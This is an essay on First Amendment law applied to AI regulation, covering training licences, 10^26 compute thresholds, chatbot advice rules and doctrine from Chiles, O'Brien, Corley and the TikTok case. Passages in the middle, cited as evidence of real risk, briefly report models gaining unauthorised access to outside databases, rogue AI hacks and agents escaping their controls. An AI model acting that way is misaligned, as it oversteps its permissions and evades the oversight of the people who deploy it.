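The unlawful-conduct route goes back to the Supreme Court's *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice Co.* (1949). A union of ice peddlers in Kansas City wanted Empire to stop selling ice to peddlers who had not joined. Empire refused because such an agreement would have broken Missouri's law against restraint of trade. The union picketed, unionised truck drivers would not cross the line, and Empire lost 85% of its business. The Court upheld an order to stop the picketing, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry on *Giboney*. The pickets were peaceful,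 but the Court regarded them as an inseparable part of a plan to make Empire break the law.

The same idea explains why a state may punish an offer to sell illegal drugs, even though the offer is only words. Similarly, informed consent laws can make a surgeon explain the risks of an operation because operating without the patient's consent would be an assault. The duty to speak therefore depends on a separate physical act.

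The route for unrelated reasons covers general rules such as the ban on outdoor fires.

The burden Colorado's law placed on speech was not incidental by either route. Chiles's clients could lawfully try to change their behaviour or attractions, and the state conceded that an unlicensed life coach could lawfully give them the same advice, so her words were not part of any separate offence. Colorado also wanted to stop her words because of their content and their possible effect on a young person who believed them. So a state's aim of preventing harm does not make a burden on speech incidental if the harm comes from someone hearing the words and believing them.

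### The dissent and the concurrence

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the lone dissenter, gave "incidental" a different meaning. She accepted that the law restricted Chiles's speech and favoured one view, but argued that the Court should have asked what the state was mainly trying to do. In her view, if the state was regulating medical treatments and one of them consists of talk, the burden on speech is incidental. She thought it irrational that a state could ban a harmful treatment given with a scalpel but not one given in words.

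Jackson also argued that no state can set medical standards without taking sides. In her example, a state may surely punish a dietician who tells an anorexic patient to eat less, while leaving alone one who tells the patient to eat more. This example is difficult for the majority, and Gorsuch did not discuss it. He offered a different example from the 1950s, when the American Psychiatric Association classed homosexuality as a mental disorder. Under Jackson's approach, he wrote, a state could probably have forbidden counsellors to affirm their gay clients.

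The two justices disagreed over whether a law's purpose or its operation should determine if its burden on speech is incidental. A legislature can nearly always name a purpose other than silencing people, which is a good reason to look at how the law operates. Jackson answered that judges could detect bad faith by checking whether a law departs from medical consensus. AI safety has no comparable set of settled professional standards, so her approach might help AI regulators less than it seems.

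Justice Elena Kagan joined the majority but wrote separately, with Justice Sonia Sotomayor, about laws that restrict speech on a subject without favouring a view on it. She wrote that such a law would raise a "different and more difficult question". Strict scrutiny exists largely to stop governments from suppressing ideas they dislike, and the Court has sometimes relaxed it for content-based rules that pose no realistic danger of such suppression, as it did for a trademark rule in 2024. Kagan thought the same might be true of many rules on what doctors and counsellors say, but left that question for another case.

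Her opinion offers the most support to a state that wants to regulate a chatbot's advice, but it had only two votes, and Jackson's would make three. The other six justices joined only Gorsuch's opinion, which repeats the general rule that content-based laws get strict scrutiny.

### Age checks in Texas

Nine months before *Chiles*, the Supreme Court used the word "incidental" much more broadly in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025). Six justices upheld a Texas law that requires commercial websites to check that visitors are at least 18 if more than a third of the site's material is sexual and harmful to minors. Sites that don't comply face penalties of up to $10,000 a day. Adults have a constitutional right to see much of this material, and the Court acknowledged that an age check burdens that right.

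Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned that a state's power to keep children away from material that is obscene for children includes the ordinary means of doing so, such as asking for proof of age, as shops do when they sell alcohol. He concluded that nobody, adult or child, has a First Amendment right to see the material without proving their age. On this reasoning, the age-check law directly regulates only unprotected activity, viewing the material without a check, and its burden on adults is incidental. Thomas compared the law with the ban on destroying draft cards and applied intermediate scrutiny. The law survived that test even on the assumption that filtering software on children's devices would work as well or better.

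Kagan dissented, joined by Sotomayor and Jackson. She listed laws the Court had treated as burdening speech incidentally, such as bans on sleeping in parks and on re-entering a military base after being barred from it. Those laws regulate conduct and only occasionally apply to protesters, whereas the Texas law applies to a website because of what the site shows. She also found Thomas's reasoning circular, since he concluded that age checks do not directly burden adults' rights by defining those rights as subject to age checks. She would have applied strict scrutiny, though she thought the law might well survive it.

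No justice cited the Texas case in *Chiles*, and the two decisions are hard to reconcile. A website breaks the Texas law by showing certain material without an age check, so the law, as applied to the website, regulates speech because of its content. The law also doesn't fit the category of laws that restrict expressive conduct, such as burning a flag, for reasons unrelated to what it expresses.

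The idea behind *Giboney* probably reconciles the Texas and Colorado rulings. Texas could lawfully forbid websites to show this material to children, and the age check enforces that ban. Colorado had no such underlying ban, because what Chiles's clients wanted to do was legal. Texas also did not favour one opinion over another. All six justices in the Texas majority later joined Gorsuch's opinion in *Chiles*, so they presumably saw no conflict.

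AEI (2025) reads the Texas ruling as narrow, which also seems the safer assumption for AI. The ruling would help a state that made companies check users' ages before a chatbot produced sexual material. Defenders of a training licence would find Thomas's reasoning harder to borrow, because he could point to decades of age checks in shops that nobody had thought unconstitutional, and licences to train models have no such history. Without that history, it is circular to argue that nobody has a right to use a model whose developer lacks a licence, which is the objection Kagan made to Thomas's reasoning.

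### Guarding weights, licensing training and restricting advice

The weight-security duty is the easiest of the AI rules to defend under *Chiles*. A developer complies by installing locks, restricting access and watching for intruders, and can still say whatever it likes. If storing weights is not expression, the case involves no speech and the state needs neither route. If a court held that it is expression, the state could still argue that its reasons have nothing to do with content, because stolen weights are dangerous whatever opinions the model produces.

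A training licence burdens more speech, but a developer breaks the rule by running processors without permission. If the licence depends only on the amount of compute and the security of the site, officials need not consider what the model might write. The licence doesn't fit the second route perfectly, because Gorsuch said that route was for expressive conduct, and training is better described as an early step towards something people will later read. Still, the licence has much more in common with the ban on outdoor fires than with Colorado's law.

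The developer would have a stronger case if officials used the licence to judge content. Suppose the statute mentions only compute and security, but an official denies a company a licence because its last chatbot kept criticising the governor. Under *Cohen* and *Chiles*, the state could not defend that denial by arguing that the statute regulates conduct in nearly every case.

Suppose a state forbids chatbots to encourage users to stop taking prescribed medicine. The state could call this a product-safety rule, and its motive might be good. But the company would break the rule only through what its chatbot said, and those words are dangerous only because a reader may act on them. Stopping one's medicine is generally legal, so the advice would not be part of any unlawful conduct. The rule also favors one viewpoint, because the chatbot may still urge users to keep taking their medicine. If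 a chatbot's answers are protected speech, this rule is very close to the law Colorado tried to defend.

The state could avoid taking sides by forbidding all personal advice about prescribed medicine. That rule would still be content-based, however, and would raise the question Kagan left open. A ban on knowingly supplying messages for a particular fraud would be much safer legally, because the messages would be part of a crime.

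NetChoice, a trade association that often challenges internet laws in court, argues in *SCOTUS to Colorado* that after the decision, states can no longer defend limits on AI systems' recommendations by calling those limits rules on business conduct. It is right about that. But it also treats the decision as a warning against mandatory disclosures, which is less convincing, because Gorsuch left in place the more lenient review for factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech.

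### Whether it matters that Chiles is a person

Regulators can reply that *Chiles* was about a human speaker. Gorsuch wrote of each individual's right to decide how to speak, and called the spoken word perhaps the most typical form of protected speech. A chatbot has no such right, and Salib would add that its answers are not its developer's speech either.

This reply may succeed, but it relies on premise 1. If a chatbot's answers are not protected, a state may restrict them without showing that the burden is incidental. If they are protected for the sake of the people who read them, the reply is much weaker. In the Texas case, the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny because the law burdened adults who wanted to view the websites, so a burden on readers' rights can trigger scrutiny even when a court calls it incidental. A user who wanted a chatbot's second opinion on her medicine could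 make a similar claim.

Regulators can also argue that the Colorado law discriminated by viewpoint and that most AI rules would not. Rules on compute and security do not, but rules on the advice chatbots give more often do. Legislatures usually want chatbots to discourage self-harm, not to avoid the subject, and a rule that requires them to discourage it favours a viewpoint, even if a sensible one.

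A state worried about bad advice from chatbots might do better to let injured users sue than to ban the advice. When Colorado compared its law to medical malpractice, the Supreme Court answered that a malpractice plaintiff must prove an injury caused by a breach of the professional's duty, which leaves more room for speech than a ban does. A law that made companies liable for injuries caused by their chatbots' careless advice would require similar proof. Jackson feared that even malpractice suits over spoken treatment might not survive the decision, and Gorsuch did not promise that they would.

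## The O'Brien test applied to rules on training runs

If a court thinks a training rule burdens some expression but isn't aimed at it, the court will apply the test from the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. O'Brien* (1968). A training licence is a hard case for this test, because refusing the licence stops a model from ever existing.

### The burnt draft card

On March 31, 1966, David O'Brien and three companions burned their draft registration cards on the steps of the South Boston Courthouse. Several FBI agents were in the crowd, and when people began attacking the men, one agent hurried him inside. O'Brien told the agents that he had acted on his beliefs and knew he was breaking federal law.

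Congress had amended the draft law the year before to punish anyone who "knowingly destroys" or "knowingly mutilates" a draft card. A federal court convicted O'Brien under the amendment and committed him to custody for up to six years. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, held the amendment unconstitutional. It reasoned that men already had to keep their cards with them at all times, so the new offence served only to single out protesters. The Supreme Court disagreed, seven to one, and reinstated the sentence.

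Chief Justice Earl Warren assumed that burning the card was expressive enough to bring in the First Amendment. He then wrote that a rule may still limit expression incidentally if it meets four conditions:

- the government has the constitutional power to make the rule;
- the rule furthers an important or substantial interest;
- that interest is unrelated to suppressing expression;
- the limit on expression is no greater than is essential to that interest.

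The draft law met all four parts of the test. A card proved that its holder had registered, helped him and his draft board contact each other, and reminded him to report a change of address. Burning it defeated those purposes whether or not anyone was watching, and the amendment applied either way. Warren contrasted this with *Stromberg v. California* (1931), in which the Court struck down a ban on displaying a flag as a sign of opposition to organised government, a law that restricted the display only because of its meaning.

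Warren's test excludes any case in which the government's interest arises "in some measure" because the communication itself is thought to be harmful. That phrase causes difficulty for AI rules, because legislators are partly afraid of what models will tell people.

O'Brien also argued that Congress had wanted to silence protest. He had some evidence, since the Senate committee had complained in its report of "dissident persons who disapprove of national policy". Warren refused to strike down an otherwise valid law on that ground, because only three members had spoken about the amendment's substance, hundreds had voted for it, and Congress could pass the same text again after a wiser speech. He added that the committees had also feared disruption of the draft. But the legal scholar Karst, in *O'Brien, United States v. 391 U.S. 367 (1968)*, thinks the history made it clear that the law was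 aimed at antiwar protest, and he notes how fond governments have become of the test.

Karst has a point about the draft law, but the Court's refusal to search for motives also has a practical use. Legislators may vote for a frontier AI bill because they worry about pathogens, worry about jobs or dislike what chatbots say about politics. Under *O'Brien*, a hostile speech from the last group would not be enough to invalidate a training licensing requirement. Courts can still consider purposes that a legislature puts in its formal findings, as the Court did with Vermont's in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011). An official who punishes one company for its opinions also faces a separate claim of retaliation.

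### How close a fit, and how much evidence

The requirement that a restriction be "no greater than is essential" doesn't mean the government must always choose the mildest rule that works. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989). After complaints about noise from concerts in Central Park, New York City made performers at an open-air stage use the city's sound equipment and its technician. The group that sued argued that the city could have set a volume limit instead. The Court upheld the rule because the city's interest in quiet would have been served less effectively without it and the rule didn't burden substantially more speech than necessary.

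Under *Ward*, a court judges a rule by its relation to the overall problem, not by how much it helps in an individual case. This matters for any numerical threshold, because a developer can't defeat a licence merely by proving that its own training run is safe.

The main authority on evidence is *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC*. Congress had required cable companies to carry local television stations. It feared that the companies would otherwise drop them and that stations would fail, harming households without cable. In 1994, the Supreme Court held that the law was content-neutral, but four justices wrote that the government must show that the harm is "real, not merely conjectural" and that the law will relieve it in a direct and material way. The Court sent the case back for more evidence. Three years later, it upheld the law 5–4 on a much larger record.

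The second decision is more deferential to legislatures than the famous phrase suggests. The Court asked whether Congress had drawn reasonable inferences from substantial evidence, not whether it had predicted correctly, and accepted a forecast about stations that had not yet failed. The Court deferred partly out of respect for Congress as an equal branch of government, so a state legislature can't count on quite as much deference.

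In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), by contrast, the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a Massachusetts law that kept people out of a 35-foot zone around the entrances of abortion clinics, which stopped some of them from talking quietly to women going in. A majority held that the law failed intermediate scrutiny because the state had not shown that it had seriously tried milder measures, such as prosecuting people who blocked the doors. A legislature need not choose the mildest rule, but it takes a risk if it goes straight to a ban without trying or studying anything weaker.

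### A ban on decryption code

The closest courts have come to applying *O'Brien* to something like an AI model is *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, which the Second Circuit decided in November 2001. Film studios encrypted DVDs with a system called CSS so that only licensed players could show them. In 1999, the Norwegian teenager Jon Johansen and others wrote DeCSS, a program that removed the encryption. Eric Corley published the program on the website of his magazine, *2600: The Hacker Quarterly*.

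*Anticircumvention, Tech Mandates, and "Trusted" Systems* (Seltzer, 2006) describes the dispute that followed as the first major battle over the studios' new rights under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a federal statute that forbids anyone to offer the public a technology designed mainly to get around such protections. Eight studios sued. The trial judge ordered the defendants to take DeCSS down. They did, but they kept linking to other sites that had it, which they called "electronic civil disobedience". The judge then prohibited the links as well.

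The Second Circuit accepted, as the Sixth Circuit had in *Junger*, that code can be speech, just as a recipe is speech although it calls for an oven. The court then distinguished the information DeCSS conveys to a person who reads its code from the program's capacity to make a computer decrypt a film. The statute applied to DeCSS solely because of that capacity and would have applied even if no one could learn anything from the program. The court therefore held that the ban was content-neutral, and compared it to a ban on selling skeleton keys that open jail cells, even if some of the keys have a slogan engraved on them.

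The ban then easily passed *O'Brien*. Preventing unauthorised access to copyrighted films was a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing ideas. The government could have prosecuted the people who copied films instead, but it did not have to use the least restrictive means. Anyone in the world could download DeCSS with a click and pass it on, and the defendants had not suggested a narrower ban that would stop this. The court also upheld the ban on links, which the trial judge had limited to people who knew that the linked site offered DeCSS, knew that offering it was unlawful, and linked to it to spread it.

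The obvious objection is that code's function can't be separated from its content. A locksmith can file the slogan off a key and the key will still turn, but DeCSS can't decrypt a film without its instructions. Corley's lawyers argued along these lines that the ban singled out scientific expression on one topic, how to get round CSS. Programmers made the same point by describing the method in plain English and even in a long poem of haiku stanzas, which another programmer could turn back into working code.

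The court's best answer is its contrast between code and a blueprint. A blueprint does nothing until a person understands it, decides to act on it and builds something, while DeCSS needs only a click. On this view, what matters is whether someone has to understand the instructions before they can cause harm, and the fact that a program consists of written instructions doesn't settle that. This seems right, but it doesn't help the programmer who wanted DeCSS only to study it and also lost access.

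Later Supreme Court decisions have made *Corley* less secure. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), the Court wrote that a law can be content-based when it defines the speech it covers by "function or purpose", which closely resembles what the Second Circuit allowed. *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022) softened this by saying that such laws are not always content-based. *McCullen* also makes it harder for a court to rely on a challenger's failure to suggest a narrower rule, since the government must now show that narrower rules would not work.

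Applied to AI, *Corley* supports the distinction *Vartuli* suggests between a model's commands to machines and its answers to people. A ban on distributing weights because they can run an automated attack on a power grid looks much like the ban on DeCSS. But a model's instructions for growing a pathogen resemble the blueprint, which the Second Circuit regarded as entirely speech.

### Who may license training, and on what evidence

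A training licence requirement is further from speech than the ban on DeCSS, because a developer can violate it without giving anything to anyone. The licence assumed here applies above 10^26 operations, and approval depends on site security and a plan for controlling the model during training.

The first *O'Brien* condition, that the rule be within the government's constitutional power, rarely decides a case, though it affects who should write the rule. Congress could rely on its power over interstate commerce, but the president probably could not act alone. Mark and Scher argue that agencies would need a new statute, because under the major questions doctrine an agency cannot find powers of vast economic importance in vague older laws.

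A state has a general power to protect health and safety, but California can't easily use it to license a data centre in Texas. It could instead forbid companies to offer Californians a model trained without a licence. In 2023, the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in cramped pens, wherever the farm was. But a ban on offering such models would take effect at deployment, when the model is finished and people want its answers, so the state would find it harder to claim that it was regulating only computation.

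Preventing mass deaths is an important government interest. Salib and colleagues point out that courts have accepted much smaller ones, such as preventing petty crime. The dispute will be about whether the harm is real, as *Turner* requires. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) reports that some once-hypothetical risks have now been documented, with models exploiting previously unknown software flaws and gaining unauthorised access to outside databases. It also describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may entrench a bad policy, but one that waits for proof may act too late.

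The evidence is strongest for harms, such as the OpenAI hack, that are smaller than those the frontier laws define. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not apply to the hack and that State Senator Scott Wiener, the law's sponsor, regards this as a mistake. No AI system has yet killed 50 people in a single incident. A legislature that cited serious cyberattacks as well as mass deaths to justify its licence could point to harms that have happened instead of relying only on a forecast.

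A forecast of harm can be enough, as the cable case shows. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), which applied stricter scrutiny than *O'Brien*, the Court also said that a government trying to prevent terrorism need not "conclusively link all the pieces in the puzzle". But a legislature would need more than a general worry about powerful AI. It could use tests in which models helped people with steps towards a weapon, records of agents escaping their controls, and testimony on how quickly these abilities are growing. Developers publish some of this evidence, which would make it harder for them to argue in court that the danger is conjectural.

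The legislature must also explain why it regulates training and not only release. There is less evidence for regulating training, but the reasoning is sound. Thieves can steal a model that its developer never meant to release, and developers use their own models internally. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argues in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that we must avoid AI systems building better AI systems ("recursive self-improvement") without human oversight. That danger could arise inside a company before the public sees any of the model's output.

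### When part of the feared harm is what a model writes

A training licence is most likely to fail the third condition, that the state's interest be unrelated to expression. A state could easily show this for stolen weights or for an agent that attacks a network. It would have more trouble with a model that teaches a user to make nerve gas. Even though the state wants to prevent poisoning and doesn't object to anyone's opinions, the harm depends on someone reading and understanding the model's words.

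Salib and colleagues answer that a safety rule restricts weights because of what they can do, not what they express. That answer works for the network attack but is weaker for the nerve gas. In *Holder*, the government was also worried about terrorism rather than ideas, yet the Court found that the law regulated speech based on its content when applied to people who wanted to teach terrorist groups how to petition the United Nations. The Court upheld the law but refused to treat it as a rule on conduct.

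A training licence has one advantage over the law in *Holder* because officials could apply it without reading anything the model wrote. The content of the model's future answers would matter only as part of the legislature's reasons for passing the statute.

Faced with those mixed reasons, a court could take "in some measure" literally and hold that *O'Brien* is unavailable once any part of the state's case depends on harmful text. Or it could uphold the licence if the risks of theft, loss of control and automated attacks would justify it on their own. The second approach seems more likely for a rule that doesn't mention output. It is also closer to what Warren did, since he relied on the smooth running of the draft even though two committee reports mentioned defiance.

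A legislature would help itself by making that case fully and leaving election misinformation and offensive answers out of its findings. If the licence would make just as much sense for a model that attacks networks but cannot write English, its purpose does not depend on what a model says, and some critics would be wrong to accuse the legislature of hiding its real purpose.

### How well 10^26 fits the danger

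A compute threshold is attractive as a legal line because a developer can calculate the total before training starts, and officials can check it without judging the model's opinions. But it is only an indirect measure of danger, which depends on what the trained model does.

According to Kaplan's article, Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. The pseudonymous writer backslashN adds in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that Anthropic's count includes the rounds of training after the main run, so it leaves out nothing that would push the totals over 10^26. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov, who estimates training budgets from outside the companies, points out that this is consistent with Anthropic's most capable models, Mythos and Fable, being above that threshold.

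The gap will probably widen as training becomes more efficient. Suppose a model takes 3 × 10^26 operations to train. On 20,000 processors that each perform 10^15 operations a second, the run would last about 174 days, and the developer would need a licence. If better methods cut the work by two thirds, training the same model would take 10^26 operations and 58 days, and the developer would no longer need a licence. A second cut of the same proportion would shorten the run to 19 days and put it at a third of the threshold. The model would be equally dangerous in all three cases. Nesov guesses that the methods that became available in 2026 amounted to about one such cut.

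Intermediate scrutiny is mainly concerned with whether a law burdens speech that the government has no good reason to burden. A threshold that misses dangerous models fits its purpose poorly, as a developer would point out, but it leaves the developers of those models free. If a state lowered the threshold to 10^25 operations, it would catch more of the dangerous models and also many more harmless ones. It would be strange for the First Amendment to require that. The Supreme Court repeated in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), which upheld a law forcing the sale of the app, that a government need not address every part of a problem at once.

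A rule's failure to cover some models can still matter in two ways. First, it can be evidence of pretext. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), California had restricted violent video games for children but not violent cartoons, and the Court took this as a sign that the state simply disliked games. That inference is weak for the 10^26 threshold, because President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the same figure to decide which developers had to report to the government, and the states adopted it when it still looked like a fair guess at where the frontier would be. The inference would be stronger if a legislature chose a new threshold that covered only companies it had quarrelled with.

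The second is *Turner*'s requirement that a rule relieve the harm in a direct and material way. Suppose seven of ten new frontier models fall below the threshold. If the three above it carry most of the risk, the licence still does a lot of good. If the risk is spread evenly, the licence reaches 30% of it, and no court has decided whether that is enough. If developers can move any model below the threshold with a few months of efficiency work, the licence may soon reach almost none of the risk. Kaplan's figures don't prove that this last case is true, but they mean a state would have to address it with evidence.

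A legislature that enacted a 10^26 threshold in 2027 would be in a worse position than one that enacted it in 2025, because it would know all this. It could protect itself by having an agency revise the threshold regularly. SB 53 already requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the statute's definitions each year.

A legislature could also look for a better measure than compute. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Companies would agree not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss tracks what a model has learned more closely than compute does. But Kaplan notes that it doesn't depend on the later reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems,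 and so it would miss some of the abilities that worry legislators. It is also less convenient for a licence, because before a run a developer can calculate the compute but only forecast the loss. A rule triggered by dangerous capabilities would fit the danger best, but it would bring officials closer to judging what a model can write.

### Where the burn ban analogy breaks

Salib and colleagues first used the analogy of a ban on outdoor fires to defend a narrower rule than a training licence. In their example, testers get a model to design a new biological weapon, and its developer cannot reliably stop users from doing the same. Under the rule, the developer would have to shelve the model until safety research catches up. They argue that this no more violates the First Amendment than a burn ban that stops protesters from burning effigies "for a time".

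As the analogy shows, a general safety rule doesn't become unconstitutional merely because it makes some expression impossible for a while. But the analogy fits less well when it comes to how much expression is at stake. Most people who light a fire outdoors in a dry August are burning leaves or cooking, and hardly anyone is burning the governor in effigy. Developers, by contrast, build frontier models largely to produce text, images and code. Scientific American's *Does the First Amendment Confer a ‘Right to Compute’?* sets out the resulting argument that limiting expressive work would be one of the main effects of a government cap on AI computation, so nobody could call it merely incidental.

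That difference makes a licence harder to defend under rational-basis review, the standard under which a state might defend its fire code. But it doesn't decide the case under *O'Brien*. The rule in *Ward* applied only to performances, and New York still won because it aimed to limit noise, regardless of what the bands played.

The analogy also depends on the hazard being measurable and temporary. Fire officials know how dry grass burns, can learn from thousands of past wildfires, and lift the ban when it rains. Nobody can say what would end the hazard from frontier AI, or whether anything will. A legislature could name a condition for lifting its restrictions, such as outside experts testing a method for controlling models and finding it reliable. Without such a condition, the state would be defending restrictions that might be permanent.

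Justice John Marshall Harlan joined the *O'Brien* opinion on the understanding that it left open rare cases in which a rule satisfies all four conditions but, in practice, completely prevents a speaker from reaching a significant audience he could not otherwise lawfully reach. O'Brien had plenty of other ways to oppose the draft. Under a training licence, people who want to write or make pictures with AI would also have other ways to do so, because they could still use every existing model and any new one below the licensing threshold. They would lose only what a larger model might have added, which is a real loss but hard to describe to a judge.

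A permit requirement for large bonfires would be a better comparison for the licence than a total burn ban. Like the compute threshold, it would miss small cases that are still dangerous, such as a campfire in dry grass.

### Reports, licences, pauses and caps

The strength of a state's case depends a lot on which restriction it chooses. Biden's order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies training models with more than 10^26 operations to tell the federal government about the run, their security and their safety tests, but let them carry on training. A reporting duty like this doesn't take a model away from anyone, so *O'Brien* is hardly an obstacle, although making a company write a report raises a separate issue of compelled speech.

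Reporting also produces evidence that a legislature would need to defend a stricter rule. GovAI presents SB 53 partly as a way for the state to learn about the risks before deciding what else to do. A legislature with two years of incident reports would have a much stronger case under *Turner* than one with only expert predictions. It could also answer *McCullen* by showing what the milder rule had failed to prevent.

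A licence requirement can stop a training run altogether. If officials approve most applications within a few weeks on published security standards, the burden is a delay and some paperwork. But if they refuse most of them, the requirement works as a ban, and the state must show that reports and inspections would not have been enough. Officials could also misuse their power to refuse, so the law on prior restraints is also relevant.

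A pause removes that power, because nobody may train above the line and so there is no application to refuse. In March 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not. A six-month pause is the measure most like the burn ban. It is also less targeted than a licence, because it stops careful developers as well as careless ones. A court would want to know what the state expected to learn or build during those months, and why a licence could not have let the safe runs go ahead. If the state kept renewing the pause without answering those questions, a court would have good reason to treat it as permanent.

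A permanent cap is the hardest of the four to defend. The state would need evidence that no security standard, test or method of control could ever make a larger run acceptable, and it is hard to see what that evidence would be today. Even so, models could still become more capable under a cap on compute. If Nesov's guess is right, a developer held at 10^26 operations can already build a model that used to take three times as many. The cap would therefore burden expression less each year and protect the public less, until the state had to lower the limit or stop claiming that it made a material difference.

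## Limits on computing power as limits on an input to speech

A government could slow AI development without mentioning training, by rationing the electricity that data centres draw or the chips they buy. Its lawyers would then argue that a rule about electricity raises no First Amendment question, so even the *O'Brien* test doesn't apply. A Supreme Court case about a bookshop supports this argument, but cases about newspaper taxes suggest that a government can also abridge speech by burdening the supplies that speakers need.

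### A bookshop and a public health law

In the autumn of 1982, a deputy sheriff investigated the Village Books and News Store in Kenmore, New York, an adult bookshop with booths for watching films. He saw customers performing sexual acts in view of the proprietor, and men offered him sex for money at least four times. The county sued under a public health law that required courts to close for one year any building used for prostitution, regardless of what else went on there.

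New York's highest court applied *O'Brien* and sided with the shop, because an order against the illegal acts could have stopped them without stopping book sales. The Supreme Court reversed, six to three, in *Arcara v. Cloud Books, Inc.* (1986). Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that O'Brien had at least tried to convey a message, while the sexual acts in the shop contained no protected expression. *O'Brien* was therefore irrelevant, and the state didn't have to show that a milder remedy would fail.

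Burger pointed out that almost every penalty costs someone some speech. A person who has to pay damages has less money for political advertisements, and a thief in prison can't make speeches in the park. A city could also close a bookshop for breaking the fire code. Courts apply First Amendment review to such penalties, he wrote, in only two situations:

- the conduct that drew the penalty had a significant expressive element, as burning a draft card did;
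- the law is aimed at something that isn't expressive but inevitably singles out people engaged in expression.

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor agreed, because otherwise even arresting a newscaster for a traffic offence would require First Amendment analysis. But she warned that the case would be different if a city used a nuisance law as a pretext for closing a shop that sold indecent books. The majority likewise did not rule out a claim of selective prosecution, which the shop had not made at trial.

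Justice Harry Blackmun, dissenting, thought the Court had let states suppress any amount of speech through general laws. He would have made New York show why it couldn't just arrest the customers. He also found it paradoxical that the shop would apparently have had more protection if passages in the books had inspired the customers' behaviour than if the books had no effect on anyone. That seems less strange if the aim is to stop censorship, since a state worried about what books inspire has a reason to care which books a shop sells.

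Later in 1986, the shop won again in New York's highest court, this time under the state constitution. The court read that constitution as still requiring the state to show that closing the shop was no broader than necessary. A developer fighting a limit on computing power in New York could rely on that ruling even if the federal claim failed.

### The tax on paper and ink

Burger's exception for laws that single out speakers came from *Minneapolis Star & Tribune Co. v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983). Minnesota taxed most retail sales but exempted newspapers. In 1971 it began to tax the paper and ink that publications used, but did not tax the components of any other goods made for retail sale. In 1974 it exempted each publication's first $100,000 worth of paper and ink each year, so only the largest publications paid the tax.

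Only 11 publishers, which produced 14 of the state's 388 paid-circulation newspapers, owed any tax that year. The Star Tribune paid $608,634 of the $893,355 the state collected. According to *Constitutional Law*, a note in the *Tulane Law Review*, the state collected $1,837,410 over 1974 and 1975, and about 97% of its newspapers paid nothing.

The U.S. Supreme Court struck down Minnesota's tax on newspapers' ink even though buying ink expresses nothing, the tax did not depend on what a newspaper printed, and nobody had shown that the legislature wanted to punish anyone. Justice O'Connor wrote for the Court that a government is unlikely to set a ruinous rate when it taxes everyone, because it has to answer to them all, but that it can threaten newspapers if it can tax them separately. Minnesota could have raised the same money by taxing businesses generally.

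Minnesota replied that its newspapers were better off than under the ordinary sales tax. Justice William Rehnquist, in dissent, did the calculation for the Star Tribune and agreed. The majority answered that courts are bad at comparing tax burdens and that special treatment, even if favorable now, could lead to worse treatment later. It also objected to the $100,000 exemption, which made the tax look like a penalty on a few large papers.

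O'Connor's fear had some historical basis. In *Grosjean v. American Press Co.* (1936), the Court had struck down a Louisiana tax of 2% on the advertising revenue of newspapers with a weekly circulation above 20,000. The tax covered 13 of at least 124 publishers. All but one of the large papers had opposed Senator Huey Long, and Long and the governor sent legislators a circular that called the measure "a tax on lying".

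A general tax is different, even when it covers speakers. In *Leathers v. Medlock* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld Arkansas's sales tax on cable television, although the state taxed other media differently. The tax covered all tangible goods and many services, so cable companies paid what most other businesses paid.

### What the TikTok case left open

It is unclear from these cases how unevenly a burden must fall on speakers before courts review it under the First Amendment. The Supreme Court had a chance to clarify this in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025). Congress had forbidden companies to distribute or maintain TikTok, a video app with more than 170 million American users, unless the app was free of Chinese control. The Court heard the case on January 10 and ruled on January 17, two days before the ban was due to take effect.

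The law regulated who controlled the app, and the justices doubted that such a rule regulates expression directly. They thought the challengers' claim was closer to the one in *Minneapolis Star*. The government did not dispute that a sale was impossible in the time allowed, so the law would in effect close a platform that millions of people used to speak. But the Court acknowledged that it had never set out "a clear framework" for deciding when such a burden calls for closer review. It did not supply one and assumed that the First Amendment applied. Justice Sonia Sotomayor thought precedent had already settled that it did.

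The Court then applied intermediate scrutiny. It considered the law content-neutral because TikTok could not escape the ban by changing its videos, and because the government wanted to stop China from collecting data about Americans. Congress had singled out one company, but *Minneapolis Star* allows that if some "special characteristic" of the company justifies it. The Court found that characteristic in the combination of TikTok's size, the data it collected and a foreign adversary's power over it. The Court accepted Congress's prediction that China might demand the data, without proof that China had already done so. Justice Neil Gorsuch doubted that the law was content-neutral but thought it served a compelling interest and was suitably tailored.

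The government had also argued that China might secretly manipulate what users saw, which sounds much more like a concern about content. The Court did not decide what test applies when a law has both kinds of justification. It found that Congress would have passed the law over the data concerns alone, so it upheld the law. A legislature with mixed reasons for limiting compute could defend the limit in the same way.

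Regulators have reason to be cautious about relying on the decision, because the Court stressed its "inherent narrowness" and deferred to Congress on a matter of national security. The Court also suggested that the number of causal steps between a rule and the lost speech might affect whether the First Amendment applies at all, which could help defenders of compute limits.

### Money, microphones and chips

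Developers can argue that a limit on compute restricts speech because it takes away something speakers need. The Supreme Court accepted this kind of argument about money in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), when it struck down limits on campaign spending, reasoning that candidates with less to spend discuss fewer issues and reach fewer people. Justice Stephen Breyer later wrote that money is not speech but matters to the First Amendment because it "enables speech".

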